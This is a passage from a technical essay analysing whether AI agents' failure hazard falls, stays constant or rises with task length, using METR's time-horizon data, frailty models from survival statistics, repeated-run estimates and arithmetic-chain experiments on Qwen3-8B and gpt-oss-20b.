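On METR's original task suite, Zhao estimated a β above 1, meaning that the hazard rises before it falls, for 15 of 32 AI models. GPT-5's β was 1.11, which puts its peak hazard at tasks of about 15 minutes. On version 1.1 of the suite, only one of 20 models had a β above 1, and GPT-5's hazard fell from the start.

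A Weibull fit describes the shape of the whole hazard curve with one number, k, so it can't show a hazard that rises and then falls. A k below 1 therefore doesn't rule out an early rise. In both the Weibull and log-logistic fits, the pooled hazard falls once tasks are longer than T50, but the fits can differ for much shorter tasks.

### The 99% horizon

This disagreement matters most for work that needs high reliability. For example, the success of an agent with a T50 of ten hours could follow a constant-hazard curve, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, or a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8.

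| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 93% | 84% | 86% |
| Success on 5-hour tasks | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| Success on 20-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 25% |
| T80 | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes | 1 hour 46 minutes |
| T99 | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds | 1.9 minutes |
| T99.9 | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 6 seconds |

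The constant-hazard curve differs visibly from the Weibull and log-logistic curves on tasks of one hour and of 40 hours, so METR's data can count against it. The Weibull and log-logistic curves differ by at most three percentage points on tasks of up to 20 hours. Around T50, a log-logistic curve drops as steeply as a Weibull curve with k = 0.72β, so k = 0.6 and β = 0.8 describe nearly the same decline. But T99 is almost four times as long on the log-logistic curve as on the Weibull curve.

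The gap comes from how each formula behaves on short tasks, where the chance of failure is close to 0.69 × (t/T50)^k on a Weibull curve and (t/T50)^β on a log-logistic one. Cutting that chance to a tenth requires a task shorter by a factor of 10 when k = 1, 46 when k = 0.6, and 18 when β = 0.8. A small difference in the exponent hardly matters in the middle of the curve, but its effect grows with each further tenfold cut in the chance of failure.

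The gap can be much wider than in this example. Ord cites a case from Hamilton's analysis in which the Weibull T99 is a twentieth of the log-logistic one. T99 is also sensitive to the slope within a single family of curves. For an agent with a ten-hour T50, the uncorrected slope of 0.60 for Claude Opus 4.6 would give a T99 of about 17 seconds, while the slope of 0.77 implied by Barry's correction for errors in task lengths would give about 90 seconds.

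Settling this requires evidence from tasks that agents almost always complete, and more results from tasks of several hours would do little to help. On one-minute tasks, the agent in the table would fail 0.1% of the time with a constant hazard, 1.5% on the Weibull curve and 0.6% on the log-logistic. In a test of 300 such tasks, the Weibull curve predicts four or five failures and the log-logistic about two. Chance or a couple of faulty tasks could easily produce that difference.

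METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. If each band covered one doubling, the range from one second to 20 hours would need 16 bands and nearly 5,000 tasks. Running the same few tasks more often wouldn't be enough, because the suite might lack the kind of task the agent fails. The share of broken or wrongly scored tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

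Agents may also have a small failure rate that doesn't depend on task length. Barry tried a log-logistic curve with success capped at 99.5%, partly because research on human reliability suggests that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. In the ten-hour example, this cap would reduce the log-logistic T99 from 1.9 minutes to 48 seconds. There would be no T99.9, because even the shortest tasks would have a success rate below 99.9%.

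Hamilton estimated that telling the curves apart at failure rates of around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally fairly independent of each other. This looks like a minimum, because 20,000 tasks at that rate would produce only two failures on average. Hamilton added that very short tasks may differ in kind from long ones, so even accurate failure rates for short tasks might not predict those for longer tasks well.

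Neither formula seems trustworthy so far from the data. A k of 0.37 would mean that people who complete half of their ten-hour tasks reach a 99% success rate only on tasks shorter than half a second. People are more reliable than that, so a curve that describes human success reasonably well over a range of hours probably breaks down at the scale of seconds.

The choice of curve also changes forecasts. If T50 doubles every four months and the curve keeps its shape, then with a constant hazard T99 reaches a given length about two years after T50 does. The delay is 2.8 years for the log-logistic curve with β = 0.8 and 3.4 years for the Weibull curve with k = 0.6. Ord thought the Weibull curve slightly more plausible a priori, despite its slightly worse fit, but concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

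Even T80 depends heavily on the statistical method. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalyzed METR's results with a method that gives each task its own difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated T80 at 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random from those of the same length, because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate. METR's own estimate was 15 minutes.

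A statistician who works with METR replied that the figure for a randomly picked task was the right one to use. However, a similar method the statistician had built gave recent AI models T80s about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human times were guesses. Moss's method treats errors in those guesses as real differences in difficulty, which widens the spread and shortens T80, while the statistician calculated horizons only from tasks that people had completed while being timed.

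## Could mixing easy and hard tasks produce the falling hazard?

Mixing easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard. If some tasks are harder for an agent than others of the same length, the pooled hazard can fall even though the hazard within every task stays constant or rises. Ord allowed for this from the start, and statisticians had found the same problem decades earlier in records of aircraft and of human deaths. One way to address it is to observe the same unit more than once, which is possible with METR's data because each agent attempts each task several times.

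### Air conditioners and human deaths

In 1963 Frank Proschan, a statistician at Boeing, studied how long the air conditioning on Boeing 720 airliners ran between failures. The data set *acfail* contains 213 of these times, each labeled with its aircraft. When Proschan pooled the times, the failure rate appeared to fall. The longer a system had run since its last failure, the less likely it was to fail in the next hour, as if the equipment became more reliable with use.

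Within each aircraft, though, the times were consistent with a constant hazard, which was higher for some planes than for others. Just after a repair, the systems running include both good and bad ones. Those that have run for several hundred hours without failing mostly belong to the better planes, so their failure rate is lower, although no system has improved.

Proschan relied on a theorem that if no unit's hazard ever rises, the pooled hazard never rises either. Constant hazards meet this condition, and if they differ between units, the pooled hazard falls. Proschan suggested that falling failure rates in other fields might have the same cause.

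James Vaupel, Kenneth Manton and Eric Stallard applied the idea to mortality in 1979. They gave each person a fixed, unobserved multiplier on the hazard, which they called frailty. Someone with a frailty of 2 has twice the standard risk of dying at every age. Frail people tend to die earlier, so the survivors at old ages are mostly robust. As a result, a generation's death rate rises more slowly with age than the risk to any one person.

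The effect can be large. In an example from *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1983), every person's hazard grows by about 4% a year, and 80% of people start with five times the hazard of the rest. Over 75 years each person's hazard grows 20-fold, but the group's death rate grows only about sixfold, because by then more than 90% of the survivors are people who started with the lower hazard.

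Vaupel and Yashin also discuss released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. Each person's risk may decline, or some people may have been likely to reoffend all along and others unlikely, so that those who still haven't reoffended after several years are mostly the low-risk ones. Which explanation is correct matters for policy, because an intervention's success depends on how individuals respond to it.

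Frailty here is how hard a task is for the AI agent compared with other tasks of the same length, and it is the same for every run of the task.

### A falling hazard from constant ones

Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half a constant hazard of 1 per hour. The success rate over all tasks of length t is the average of two exponential curves:

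S(t) = ½ exp(−0.1t) + ½ exp(−t)

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success | Easy tasks as a share of successes | Pooled hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% | 71% | 0.36 |
| 3 hours | 74% | 5% | 40% | 94% | 0.16 |
| 6 hours | 55% | 0.2% | 28% | over 99% | 0.10 |

The pooled hazard is the average hazard of the tasks the agent has not yet failed, so it can fall even though each task's hazard stays constant. At the start it is the average of 0.1 and 1, or 0.55. By three hours the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks. Easy tasks make up 94% of those remaining, and the pooled hazard is 0.94 × 0.1 + 0.06 × 1, or about 0.16. It then approaches 0.1.

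An analyst who saw only the overall success rates would find a T50 of one hour 48 minutes and a T80 of 26 minutes. Although every task in the example has a k of 1, a Weibull curve through those two points has a k of 0.81, which is within the range of 0.6 to 0.9 that Hamilton estimated for the leading AI models.

The difference matters when deciding whether to split a long plan among several agents. *on economics of a s i agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that splitting is strictly worse than having one agent retry the plan, because k is below 1 and so each fresh agent starts again at the high initial failure rate. That doesn't follow if the hazard falls because easy and hard tasks are pooled. In the example above, a fresh agent that takes over an easy six-hour task at the halfway point has a hazard of 0.1 per hour, the same as the agent it replaced. The initial hazard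 was as high as 0.55 because half of the tasks in the pool were hard.

Pooling can also hide a rising hazard. Let π be the hard tasks' share of those not yet failed, and let h₁ and h₂ be the hazards of hard and easy tasks. Differentiating the formulas that Vaupel and Yashin give for a group of two types shows how fast the pooled hazard changes:

π h₁′ + (1 − π) h₂′ − π(1 − π)(h₁ − h₂)²

The first two terms are the average change within tasks. The last term is the variance of the hazards among the tasks not yet failed, and it always pulls the pooled hazard down. In the example it starts at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9², or 0.20, so the hazard within every task could rise by almost 0.2 per hour with each hour of work and the pooled hazard would still fall at first.

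Suppose each task's hazard rises by 0.1 per hour, so that after t hours easy tasks have a hazard of 0.1 + 0.1t and hard ones 1 + 0.1t. The pooled hazard falls from 0.55 at the start to 0.43 at two hours, then climbs. The result is a bathtub curve, even though the hazard of every task only rises. Vaupel and Yashin give a similar example for machines and add that someone who watched only briefly would see a steady decline.

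### What a success curve leaves open

Zhao worked out which within-task hazards could produce the curves that METR fits. For any log-logistic curve with a slope β of at most 1, there is a mix of tasks, each with a constant hazard, whose overall success rate follows the curve exactly.

The case β = 1 takes one line to check. Suppose the tasks' hazards λ follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/T50. The overall success rate is the average of exp(−λt) over that distribution:

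S(t) = ∫ exp(−λt) × T50 exp(−λT50) dλ = T50/(T50 + t) = 1/(1 + t/T50)

Integrating over all positive values of λ gives METR's formula with β = 1. If T50 is ten hours, the average hazard is 0.1 per hour. The easiest tenth of the tasks have hazards below 0.011 and the hardest tenth have hazards above 0.23, about 22 times as high. For β below 1, the hazards have to be even more spread out.

Spreads of this size are plausible. In the discussion under *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss reports that a sizable share of METR's tasks are as hard for AI as a typical task 22 times as long. Some of that spread probably comes from errors in the human times, which Moss treated as exact.

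The same argument covers falling and rising hazards. Zhao supposes that each task has a frailty Z and that the agent completes a task of length t with probability

p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

Here the within-task shape k is the same for every task, and the spread of Z is the same at every length. Under this model, a log-logistic curve with slope β is compatible with any k from β upward, and with no k below β. GPT-5's slope of 0.79 on version 1.1 of METR's suite is therefore compatible with a slowly falling hazard (k = 0.79), a constant one (k = 1) or a steeply rising one (k = 2 or more).

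Halving the length of an already short task divides its chance of failure by about 2^k. On METR's curve, halving the length of very short tasks divides the overall chance of failure by about 2^β. Averaging over tasks can slow this decline, because the hardest tasks still fail nearly every time even when they are shorter. But averaging can't speed up the decline, because the average can't shrink faster than the fastest-shrinking failure rate in it. So β can be less than k but never more.

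In this model, k can exceed β only if the frailties are so spread out that their average is infinite. This requirement isn't a strong objection to the model, because a task that an agent can never do has an infinite hazard.

On a log-logistic curve, β is at most 1 exactly when T80 is at most a quarter of T50. GPT-5's T80 of 25 minutes was well under a quarter of its T50 of 137 minutes, so its curve is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's T80 of 15 minutes was almost exactly a quarter of its T50 of 59 minutes, so its curve is compatible with a constant or rising hazard, but barely with a falling one. A β clearly above 1 would be compatible only with a rising hazard.

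The same rule applies to Weibull fits. The k that Hamilton estimated from the pooled data is a lower bound on the within-task k, so the estimates of 0.6 to 0.9 for AI models and 0.37 for people can't show that the hazard falls within tasks. The human estimate could be lower because the tasks varied more in difficulty and the testers varied more in skill. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and widely varying difficulty, a Weibull fit to the pooled results gave a k of 0.53, so pooling alone can produce a steeper fall than Hamilton found in the leading models.

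Better curve-fitting doesn't help, because even a curve that predicted the pooled success rate perfectly would leave k undetermined above the bound. Zhao credits Ranadhir Ghosh and Pranay Mahendrakar with making this point informally in 2026, Ghosh in the documentation for the software package HorizonKit. Mahendrakar's *Three hazards under one horizon* argues that the constant-hazard, step-by-step and log-logistic accounts describe different levels of the same data. According to Mahendrakar, the trend in T50 barely depends on which account is right, but every forecast of high reliability does. Mahendrakar recommends that benchmarks report how success rates vary from task to task over repeated attempts.

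### What a second attempt adds

Proschan could separate good planes from bad because each plane had failed several times. With one failure per plane, the pooled times would have looked the same, and he could not have detected the mixture from them. Economists face a similar problem when people leave a state such as unemployment at a falling rate, and Zhao notes that observing several spells per person can resolve it.

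A second run does the same job for an agent. Two runs of one task accumulate twice the hazard of a single run, so the chance that both succeed is

p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the chance of succeeding once at a task of the same frailty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging over all the tasks gives Zhao's formula:

Chance that two runs both succeed at length t = S(2^(1/k) t)

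In the example with easy and hard tasks, k is 1, so two successes on the same three-hour task should be as likely as one success on a six-hour task. The chance of two successes at three hours is ½ × 0.741² + ½ × 0.050², and the chance of one success at six hours is ½ × 0.549 + ½ × 0.002. Both come to 0.276. If all three-hour tasks were equally hard, the chance of two successes would be the square of the overall success rate, 0.395², or 0.156, so the difference comes from mixing easy and hard tasks.

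Repeated runs help because they show how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If the agent consistently passes some tasks and fails others, difficulty varies a lot and averaging has greatly flattened the success curve. The curve within each task must then be much steeper than the pooled curve, so k is well above β. If repeated runs agree only slightly more than chance would predict, averaging has flattened the curve less and k is closer to β.

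The figures below are for a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8 and a T50 of ten hours. At any given task length, a single run has the same success rate in all three rows.

| Hazard within each task | Both of two runs succeed on 10-hour tasks | Length at which both succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 33% | 4 hours 12 minutes |
| Constant (k = 1) | 36% | 5 hours |
| Rising (k = 2) | 43% | 7 hours 4 minutes |

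The gap between a constant hazard and a falling one is only three percentage points here, so detecting it takes many tasks.

The last column gives a test that doesn't depend on the Weibull formula. Two runs together have twice the cumulative hazard of one, so each run can have only half as much if both are to succeed at the same rate as a single run. Under a constant hazard, requiring two successes should therefore cut the horizon exactly in half. If the average hazard falls as the task goes on, the first half of the task has more than half the cumulative hazard, so the horizon should shrink by more than half. If the average hazard rises, the horizon should shrink by less than half.

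Zhao reports that in 2026 Alfredo Merlet Echavarría compared each model's usual horizon on METR's tasks with the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. If hazards were constant, the usual horizon would be four times as long. On average it was 2.33 times as long on METR's original suite and 2.39 times as long on version 1.1. In Zhao's model these ratios correspond to a within-task k of about 1.6. Merlet Echavarría treated the ratio as a measure of the gap between what an agent can sometimes do and what it does reliably, and drew no conclusions about hazards.

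### How often an agent's runs agree

Nguyen and Fithian counted how often an agent's runs at the same task all passed or all failed. Under METR's curve, this would happen for about 60% of the sets of runs if tasks of the same length were equally hard and the runs were independent. It happened for 83% of them.

The 60% is high because most models in METR's data attempted many tasks far shorter or longer than their T50, where nearly every run passes or nearly every run fails. On a task where the agent has an even chance, six independent runs would all agree only 3% of the time. The difference between 60% and 83% comes mainly from tasks nearer the T50, as in GPT-5's split record on tasks of about two hours.

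A task's difficulty also depends partly on the model attempting it. In the item-response analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, runs of the same model on the same task agreed more than the task's difficulty and the model's overall ability could explain. Two models of equal overall ability can be good at different tasks. Zhao's method allows for this because it treats each model separately and lets a task's frailty differ between models.

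Moss found a much shorter T80 for a randomly picked task than for one of average difficulty, and originally described METR's curve as the one for tasks of average difficulty. METR replied that its method comes closer to a curve for randomly picked tasks, because the success rate at one hour includes every run at every task of about that length. Moss then withdrew the description.

High agreement shows that the tasks differ in difficulty. Determining whether the hazard within them rises, stays constant or falls requires a formal estimate that compares the agreement with the slope of the success curve.

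### METR's repeated runs

Zhao made that estimate from the run-by-run results that METR has published for its original suite of 170 tasks and for version 1.1. The method fits a log-logistic curve to each model's success rates, then shifts the curve toward shorter tasks until it matches the rate at which both runs in a pair succeed. If a model passes four of its six runs at a task, for example, both runs succeed in 12 of the 30 ordered pairs, or 40%. The size of the shift, counted in halvings of task length, is the estimate of 1/k. A shift of one halving means a constant hazard, and a smaller shift means a rising hazard.

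No model showed clear evidence of a falling within-task hazard. Zhao tried more than 600 combinations of model, task selection and task weighting, and the 95% interval for k did not lie entirely below 1 in any of them. As Zhao acknowledges, this result is weaker than it sounds, because the combinations reuse the same runs and failing to find a falling hazard doesn't rule one out.

For the strongest models, those with a T50 of at least 100 minutes, many of the intervals for k lay entirely above 1, which suggests a rising hazard. The table counts the models with such intervals.

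| Runs and tasks used | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks with at least two runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs started at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Every task given equal weight | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only tasks of 8 minutes or more | 4 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only tasks of 4 hours or less | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
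| Only tasks with estimated human times | no estimate | 0 of 6 |

Correcting for pooling can turn an apparently falling hazard into a rising one, as it does for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's pooled curve on version 1.1 has a slope of 0.61, which on its own suggests a quickly falling hazard, but Zhao's estimate of its within-task k is 1.9, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.4. At k = 1.9, the hazard four hours into a task would be about three and a half times the hazard at one hour. Claude Opus 4 was the exception among the ten models on version 1.1, with an estimate of 1.3 and an interval that includes 1 (0.9 to 2.0).

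As with Hamilton's estimates, the results for nine of the ten models aren't independent confirmations, because the models were tested on largely the same tasks. Zhao also didn't adjust for the number of intervals calculated.

The bottom two rows are the most troubling. On version 1.1, the evidence for a rising hazard disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that people completed while being timed. Smaller samples give wider intervals, so some loss was to be expected. But the estimates moved too. Across all the models that Zhao could analyze, the median estimate corresponds to a k of 1.5 with every task included, 1.3 with measured times only, and 1.0 with estimated times only. (The last figure covers 13 models instead of 20, so it isn't strictly comparable.)

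The full set of tasks gives a higher k than either part of it, which is suspicious. This may be because the two kinds of task occur at different lengths. A statistician who works with METR commented under Moss's post that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had human timings, so the set shifts from measured times to guesses as tasks get longer. If the guesses tend to be too low, or if those tasks are harder for other reasons, success will drop faster with length in the full set than within either group. The method would count that extra drop as a rising hazard. Zhao names the changing mix of tasks and errors in the human times as possible causes but couldn't establish that either was responsible.

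The results on the original suite hold up better. All five of its leading models still had intervals above 1 when Zhao used only runs started at different times, and three did with measured human times. For two of them, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3, the success curve alone suggested the same result, because its estimated slope was above 1.

### What the estimates assume

Several things besides the hazard within a task can change the estimates. Zhao calculated the effect of each in small invented examples, where the true k was known.

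| Possible problem | Effect on the estimated k |
|---|---|
| Runs of a task pass or fail together for reasons other than its difficulty | Too high: a correlation of 0.1 turns a k of 2 into 2.7 |
| The mix of task types changes with length | Either direction: a k of 2 becomes 1.4 or 3.1 |
| Human times contain random errors | Too low, by 5 to 10% |
| The number of runs depends on how hard a task is | Too low in both examples: a k of 1 becomes 0.9 or 0.6 |
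| The analyst drops tasks that every model or no model solves | Too low in the example: a k of 1 becomes 0.6 |

Correlation between runs is the main reason to doubt a rising hazard. If a fault in the test set-up spoils a whole batch of runs that METR started within the same hour, they fail together for a reason unrelated to the task, and the method counts this as a difference in difficulty. The correlation would have to be large to explain the results away, between 0.26 and 0.65 for the leading models on version 1.1 and higher on the original suite. Zhao compared pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches and found no sign of extra agreement within batches on version 1.1. However, the comparison is not very sensitive, and it detected a true correlation of 0.1 in at most 13% of simulations. Using only pairs from different batches avoids the problem, unless the fault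 lasts from one batch to the next.

Errors in human times have the opposite effect. When Zhao corrected for them using Barry's estimate, the median k of the leading models on version 1.1 rose from 1.9 to 2.3. This correction is appropriate if the recorded times scatter around the true ones, as they do with a stopwatch. If the true times scatter around the recorded ones instead, as they might when experts guess in round numbers, the method needs no correction and applying this one makes k too high.

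Zhao's model can also fail to fit. If it were exactly right, the rate of three successes in three runs would give the same k as the rate of two in two. The two estimates differed significantly for five of the 20 AI models on version 1.1 and three of 31 on the original suite. The method also assumes that the pooled curve is log-logistic. Without that assumption, Zhao's intervals were too wide to be useful.

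The hardest assumption to check is that tasks of every length are equally hard per hour. If METR's long tasks are harder from the first minute than its short ones, success will fall faster with length than it would from the hazard within any single task alone, and the estimate of k will be too high.

*The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, an anonymous 2026 paper, independently reached a similar conclusion about METR's data, according to Zhao, who says it was under review for a machine-learning conference in November 2026. The paper uses repeated runs to estimate the whole distribution of task difficulty without assuming a formula for it, and it also finds corrected values of k above 1. It further shows that if difficulty grows with task length, so that the hazard per hour is proportional to the task's total length raised to some power g, comparisons between tasks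 of different lengths measure k + g. No amount of such data can separate k from g.

Suppose the measured k is 2, about what Zhao found for the leading models. If the hazard within each task is constant, g must be 1, so a ten-hour task would have ten times the hazard per hour of a one-hour task from its first minute. That is a big difference, but METR's suite ranges from questions that take a person seconds to projects that take days. If ten-hour tasks were only about three times as hazardous per hour, g would be 0.5 and the within-task k would be 1.5, so the hazard would still rise within each task. It would fall only if g exceeded 1.

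Reading k as a within-task shape also requires the prefix assumption, which is that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task. METR never ran one task at two lengths, so we can't tell from its results how much g or a failure of this assumption contributes to the measured k.

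## Do the same steps become more error-prone in a longer task?

In controlled experiments, Zhao gave two language models chains of arithmetic steps, and both got the same opening steps right less often when the chain was longer. This violates the prefix assumption, which must hold for the estimates of k from METR's data to describe what happens inside a task.

Arithmetic chains are very different from the software projects in METR's suite. The experiments show that the assumption can fail, but they don't establish whether it fails for agents doing real work.

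### Why end results don't reveal the problem

Suppose an agent completes 90% of its 24-step tasks and 50% of its 48-step tasks. Two explanations of what happens during the longer tasks fit these results equally well.

| | Assumption holds | Assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| 24-step tasks, all steps right | 90% | 90% |
| 48-step tasks, first 24 steps right | 90% | 71% |
| 48-step tasks, all steps right | 50% | 50% |

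If the assumption holds, long tasks are about as risky as short ones at first and then become much riskier. The agent fails 10% of long tasks in the first half and 44% of the remaining ones in the second half. If it instead fails as in the right-hand column, the hazard barely changes during a long task (29% and then 30%), but from the first step it is higher than in a short task. An evaluator who records only whether the agent finished each task sees only the top and bottom rows, which are the same in both columns.

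Zhao proves that no statistical method can overcome this problem. As long as lengthening a task never raises its success rate, a single survival curve can fit the results, with each short task treated as the start of a longer one.

End results can refute the assumption only in special cases. One is when an agent passes a longer task more often than it passes the opening of that task on its own. Repeated runs of each task can reveal another. Suppose an agent always passes half of its 24-step tasks and always fails the other half, but passes every 48-step task half the time. Both success rates are 50%, but if the long tasks began like the short ones, the agent would have to fail half of the long tasks every time.

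A better test uses tasks of different lengths that share their first steps, say the first 24, and checks whether each run is still correct after them.

### One chain at two lengths

Each of Zhao's tasks gives the model a starting number and two lists. At every step the model multiplies the current number by the next entry in the first list, adds the next entry in the second, and reports the result. If the starting number is 3 and the first entries are 2 and −1, the first result is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. All results are single digits. The 24-step version of a task uses the first 24 entries of each list in the 48-step version, so the first 24 steps are identical in both.

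The first model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, set to write out its reasoning before answering. Zhao drew 100 new chains for each experiment and ran each chain eight times at each length. Zhao submitted all the requests together in random order, so a temporary fault was unlikely to affect one length more than the other.

In the pilot, 87% of runs (697 of 800) had the first 24 steps right when the task had 24 steps, but only 72% (573 of 800) did when it had 48, although the arithmetic in those steps was the same. The longer version did worse on 65 chains, better on 17, and equally well on 18. If length made no difference, each chain's gap would be equally likely to favor either version. Zhao therefore flipped the signs of the gaps at random 20,000 times, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 of these repetitions produced an average gap as large as the real one.

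The fall recurred every time.

| Experiment | Lengths | Fall in runs with the shared steps right (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Replication, same sampling settings | 24 and 48 | 14.0 | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Replication, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Breakdown of causes, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 | 5.1 to 14.1 |
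| Second model, gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 | 26.0 to 36.7 |

The second model, an open one from OpenAI, needed longer chains because it made too few errors at 24 steps.

In the replication with recommended settings, most of the gap between Qwen3-8B's results on the two lengths opened on steps 19 to 24. The results were level after six steps and only two points apart after 18. The failure rate on those last six steps of the short version was 1.8%, compared with 13.4% on the same steps when the task continued to step 48. Entries near the end of a list may be easier to find, which would help the short version on these steps. However, gpt-oss-20b failed more often in the longer task even before the final steps of the shorter one. Its failure rate on steps 25 to 30 was 1.6% in the 48-step version and 7.2% in the 96-step version.

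### Longer lists or more steps?

A 48-step task requires the model to pick entries out of longer lists and produce more results than a 24-step one. To separate these effects, Zhao gave the model lists of 48 entries but asked for only 24 results, by adding the sentence "output only the first 24 values" to the prompt. Because that sentence might itself affect accuracy, Zhao also tried it with lists of 24. Together these variants split the fall in accuracy into three parts.

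| Part of the fall (percentage points) | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Added sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Longer lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| More steps requested | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

(The minus sign means that accuracy was slightly higher with the sentence. The parts for gpt-oss-20b miss the total by 0.1 because of rounding.)

On Qwen3-8B, longer lists account for the whole fall, and the effect of requesting more steps could easily be zero (interval −3.5 to 5.8 points), although the earlier replication found a small effect of 3.7 points. On gpt-oss-20b, longer lists account for about half of the fall and requesting more steps for about a third. The comparison for requested steps is slightly confounded because the full-length task also drops the added sentence.

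Some of the second model's fall came from runs with no usable answer. At 96 steps, 69 of 800 runs gave none, compared with at most 17 in any other version. Even if all 69 had the first 48 steps right, the fall would be at least 22.8 points. The part of the fall due to requesting more steps is less certain and could shrink to 2.7 points.

The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far less text than usually causes trouble for language models. But the model also wrote 1.42 times as much, so the cause could be either searching a longer list or writing longer working. Many errors seem to come from taking the wrong list entry. Of 1,066 wrong results that Zhao could check, 68% matched what the model would get from an entry one or two places away from the right one. Many single-digit results match by chance, and 38% also matched an entry five or six places away, so the 68% overstates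 the share of real slips.

### The second half of a run

Zhao also compared two checkpoints in the same runs to test whether the hazard rises within a run. This test doesn't need the prefix assumption. The chance of getting through 48 steps is the square of the chance of getting through the first 24 if the hazard is constant, and higher than that if the average hazard falls with progress. Zhao estimated the square separately for each chain from pairs of runs, so a mix of easy and hard chains can't distort the result.

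In the pilot, 72% of the 48-step runs had the first 24 steps right, so a constant hazard would have let at least 51% finish without an error. The actual share was 49.5 points below the constant-hazard prediction. The shortfall was between 52 and 64 points in the other Qwen3-8B tests and 13 points for gpt-oss-20b at 96 steps. This means hazard built up faster in the second half of at least some chains. The test doesn't show that this happened in most chains or that the risk rose at every step.

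The later steps were not harder in themselves. When Zhao posed steps 25 to 48 as a new 24-step task, starting from the correct 24th result, the failure rate in each block of six steps was between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step task. Starting afresh shortened the lists and also removed the model's earlier working from its context (the text it has in front of it), so the experiment doesn't show which of these changes helped. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model's own earlier output can be enough to make its reasoning less reliable. In practice, starting afresh requires someone to know that the intermediate result is correct.

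The hazard rose in both the first replication and the pilot, but the runs' pass-or-fail end results exaggerated the rise because they mixed it with the effect of total length. In the first replication, Zhao's method gave a k of 5.2 from end results at the two lengths, while checkpoints within the 48-step runs gave 3.6. The same gap appeared in the pilot. The k of about 2 that Zhao found for the leading models in METR's data could be too high for the same reason.

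How much this carries over to agents is uncertain. Zhao tested two open models on one family of tasks, with no tools and no environment to give feedback. Even under the same conditions, two sets of chains had failure rates of 1.8% and 5.4% on steps 19 to 24. Nobody has shown how the number of requested arithmetic steps relates to human time. For METR's tasks, the main question is whether longer projects also give the agent more material at the start, such as a larger codebase or a longer specification.

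### Risk that grows with progress

A model's own mistakes can make further mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word and adds its number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the total changes by the right amount, even if the total was already wrong. Nearly all the models did the first turn almost perfectly, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

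To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which suggests that the length of the context lowers accuracy. This drop had almost disappeared in very large models, but they too became less accurate as the share of errors in their history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. One possible reason is that models learn in training to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so errors in the history make further errors more likely.

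Self-conditioning requires an earlier error, so it can't explain the first one. Where a single wrong step fails the run, as in Zhao's chains, it adds little to the hazard. It matters more in ordinary agent work, where a clumsy plan or a small bug can persist for hours before a fatal error. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough, since an agent that keeps repeating a mistake may just be stuck on something it can't do.

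*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for the feedback. If a step fails with probability q after a clean history, and each earlier error adds c to that probability, the chance of an error at step t is about

q × (1 + c)^(t−1)

With q = 1% and c = 0.02, it reaches 2.6% by step 50. The formula is illustrative and has not been fitted to any model.

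Reasoning changed the result in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of only correct ones. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to previous answers. Telling models to check their earlier totals worked less well. It helped Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled the context, and accuracy then collapsed sooner than it did without them.

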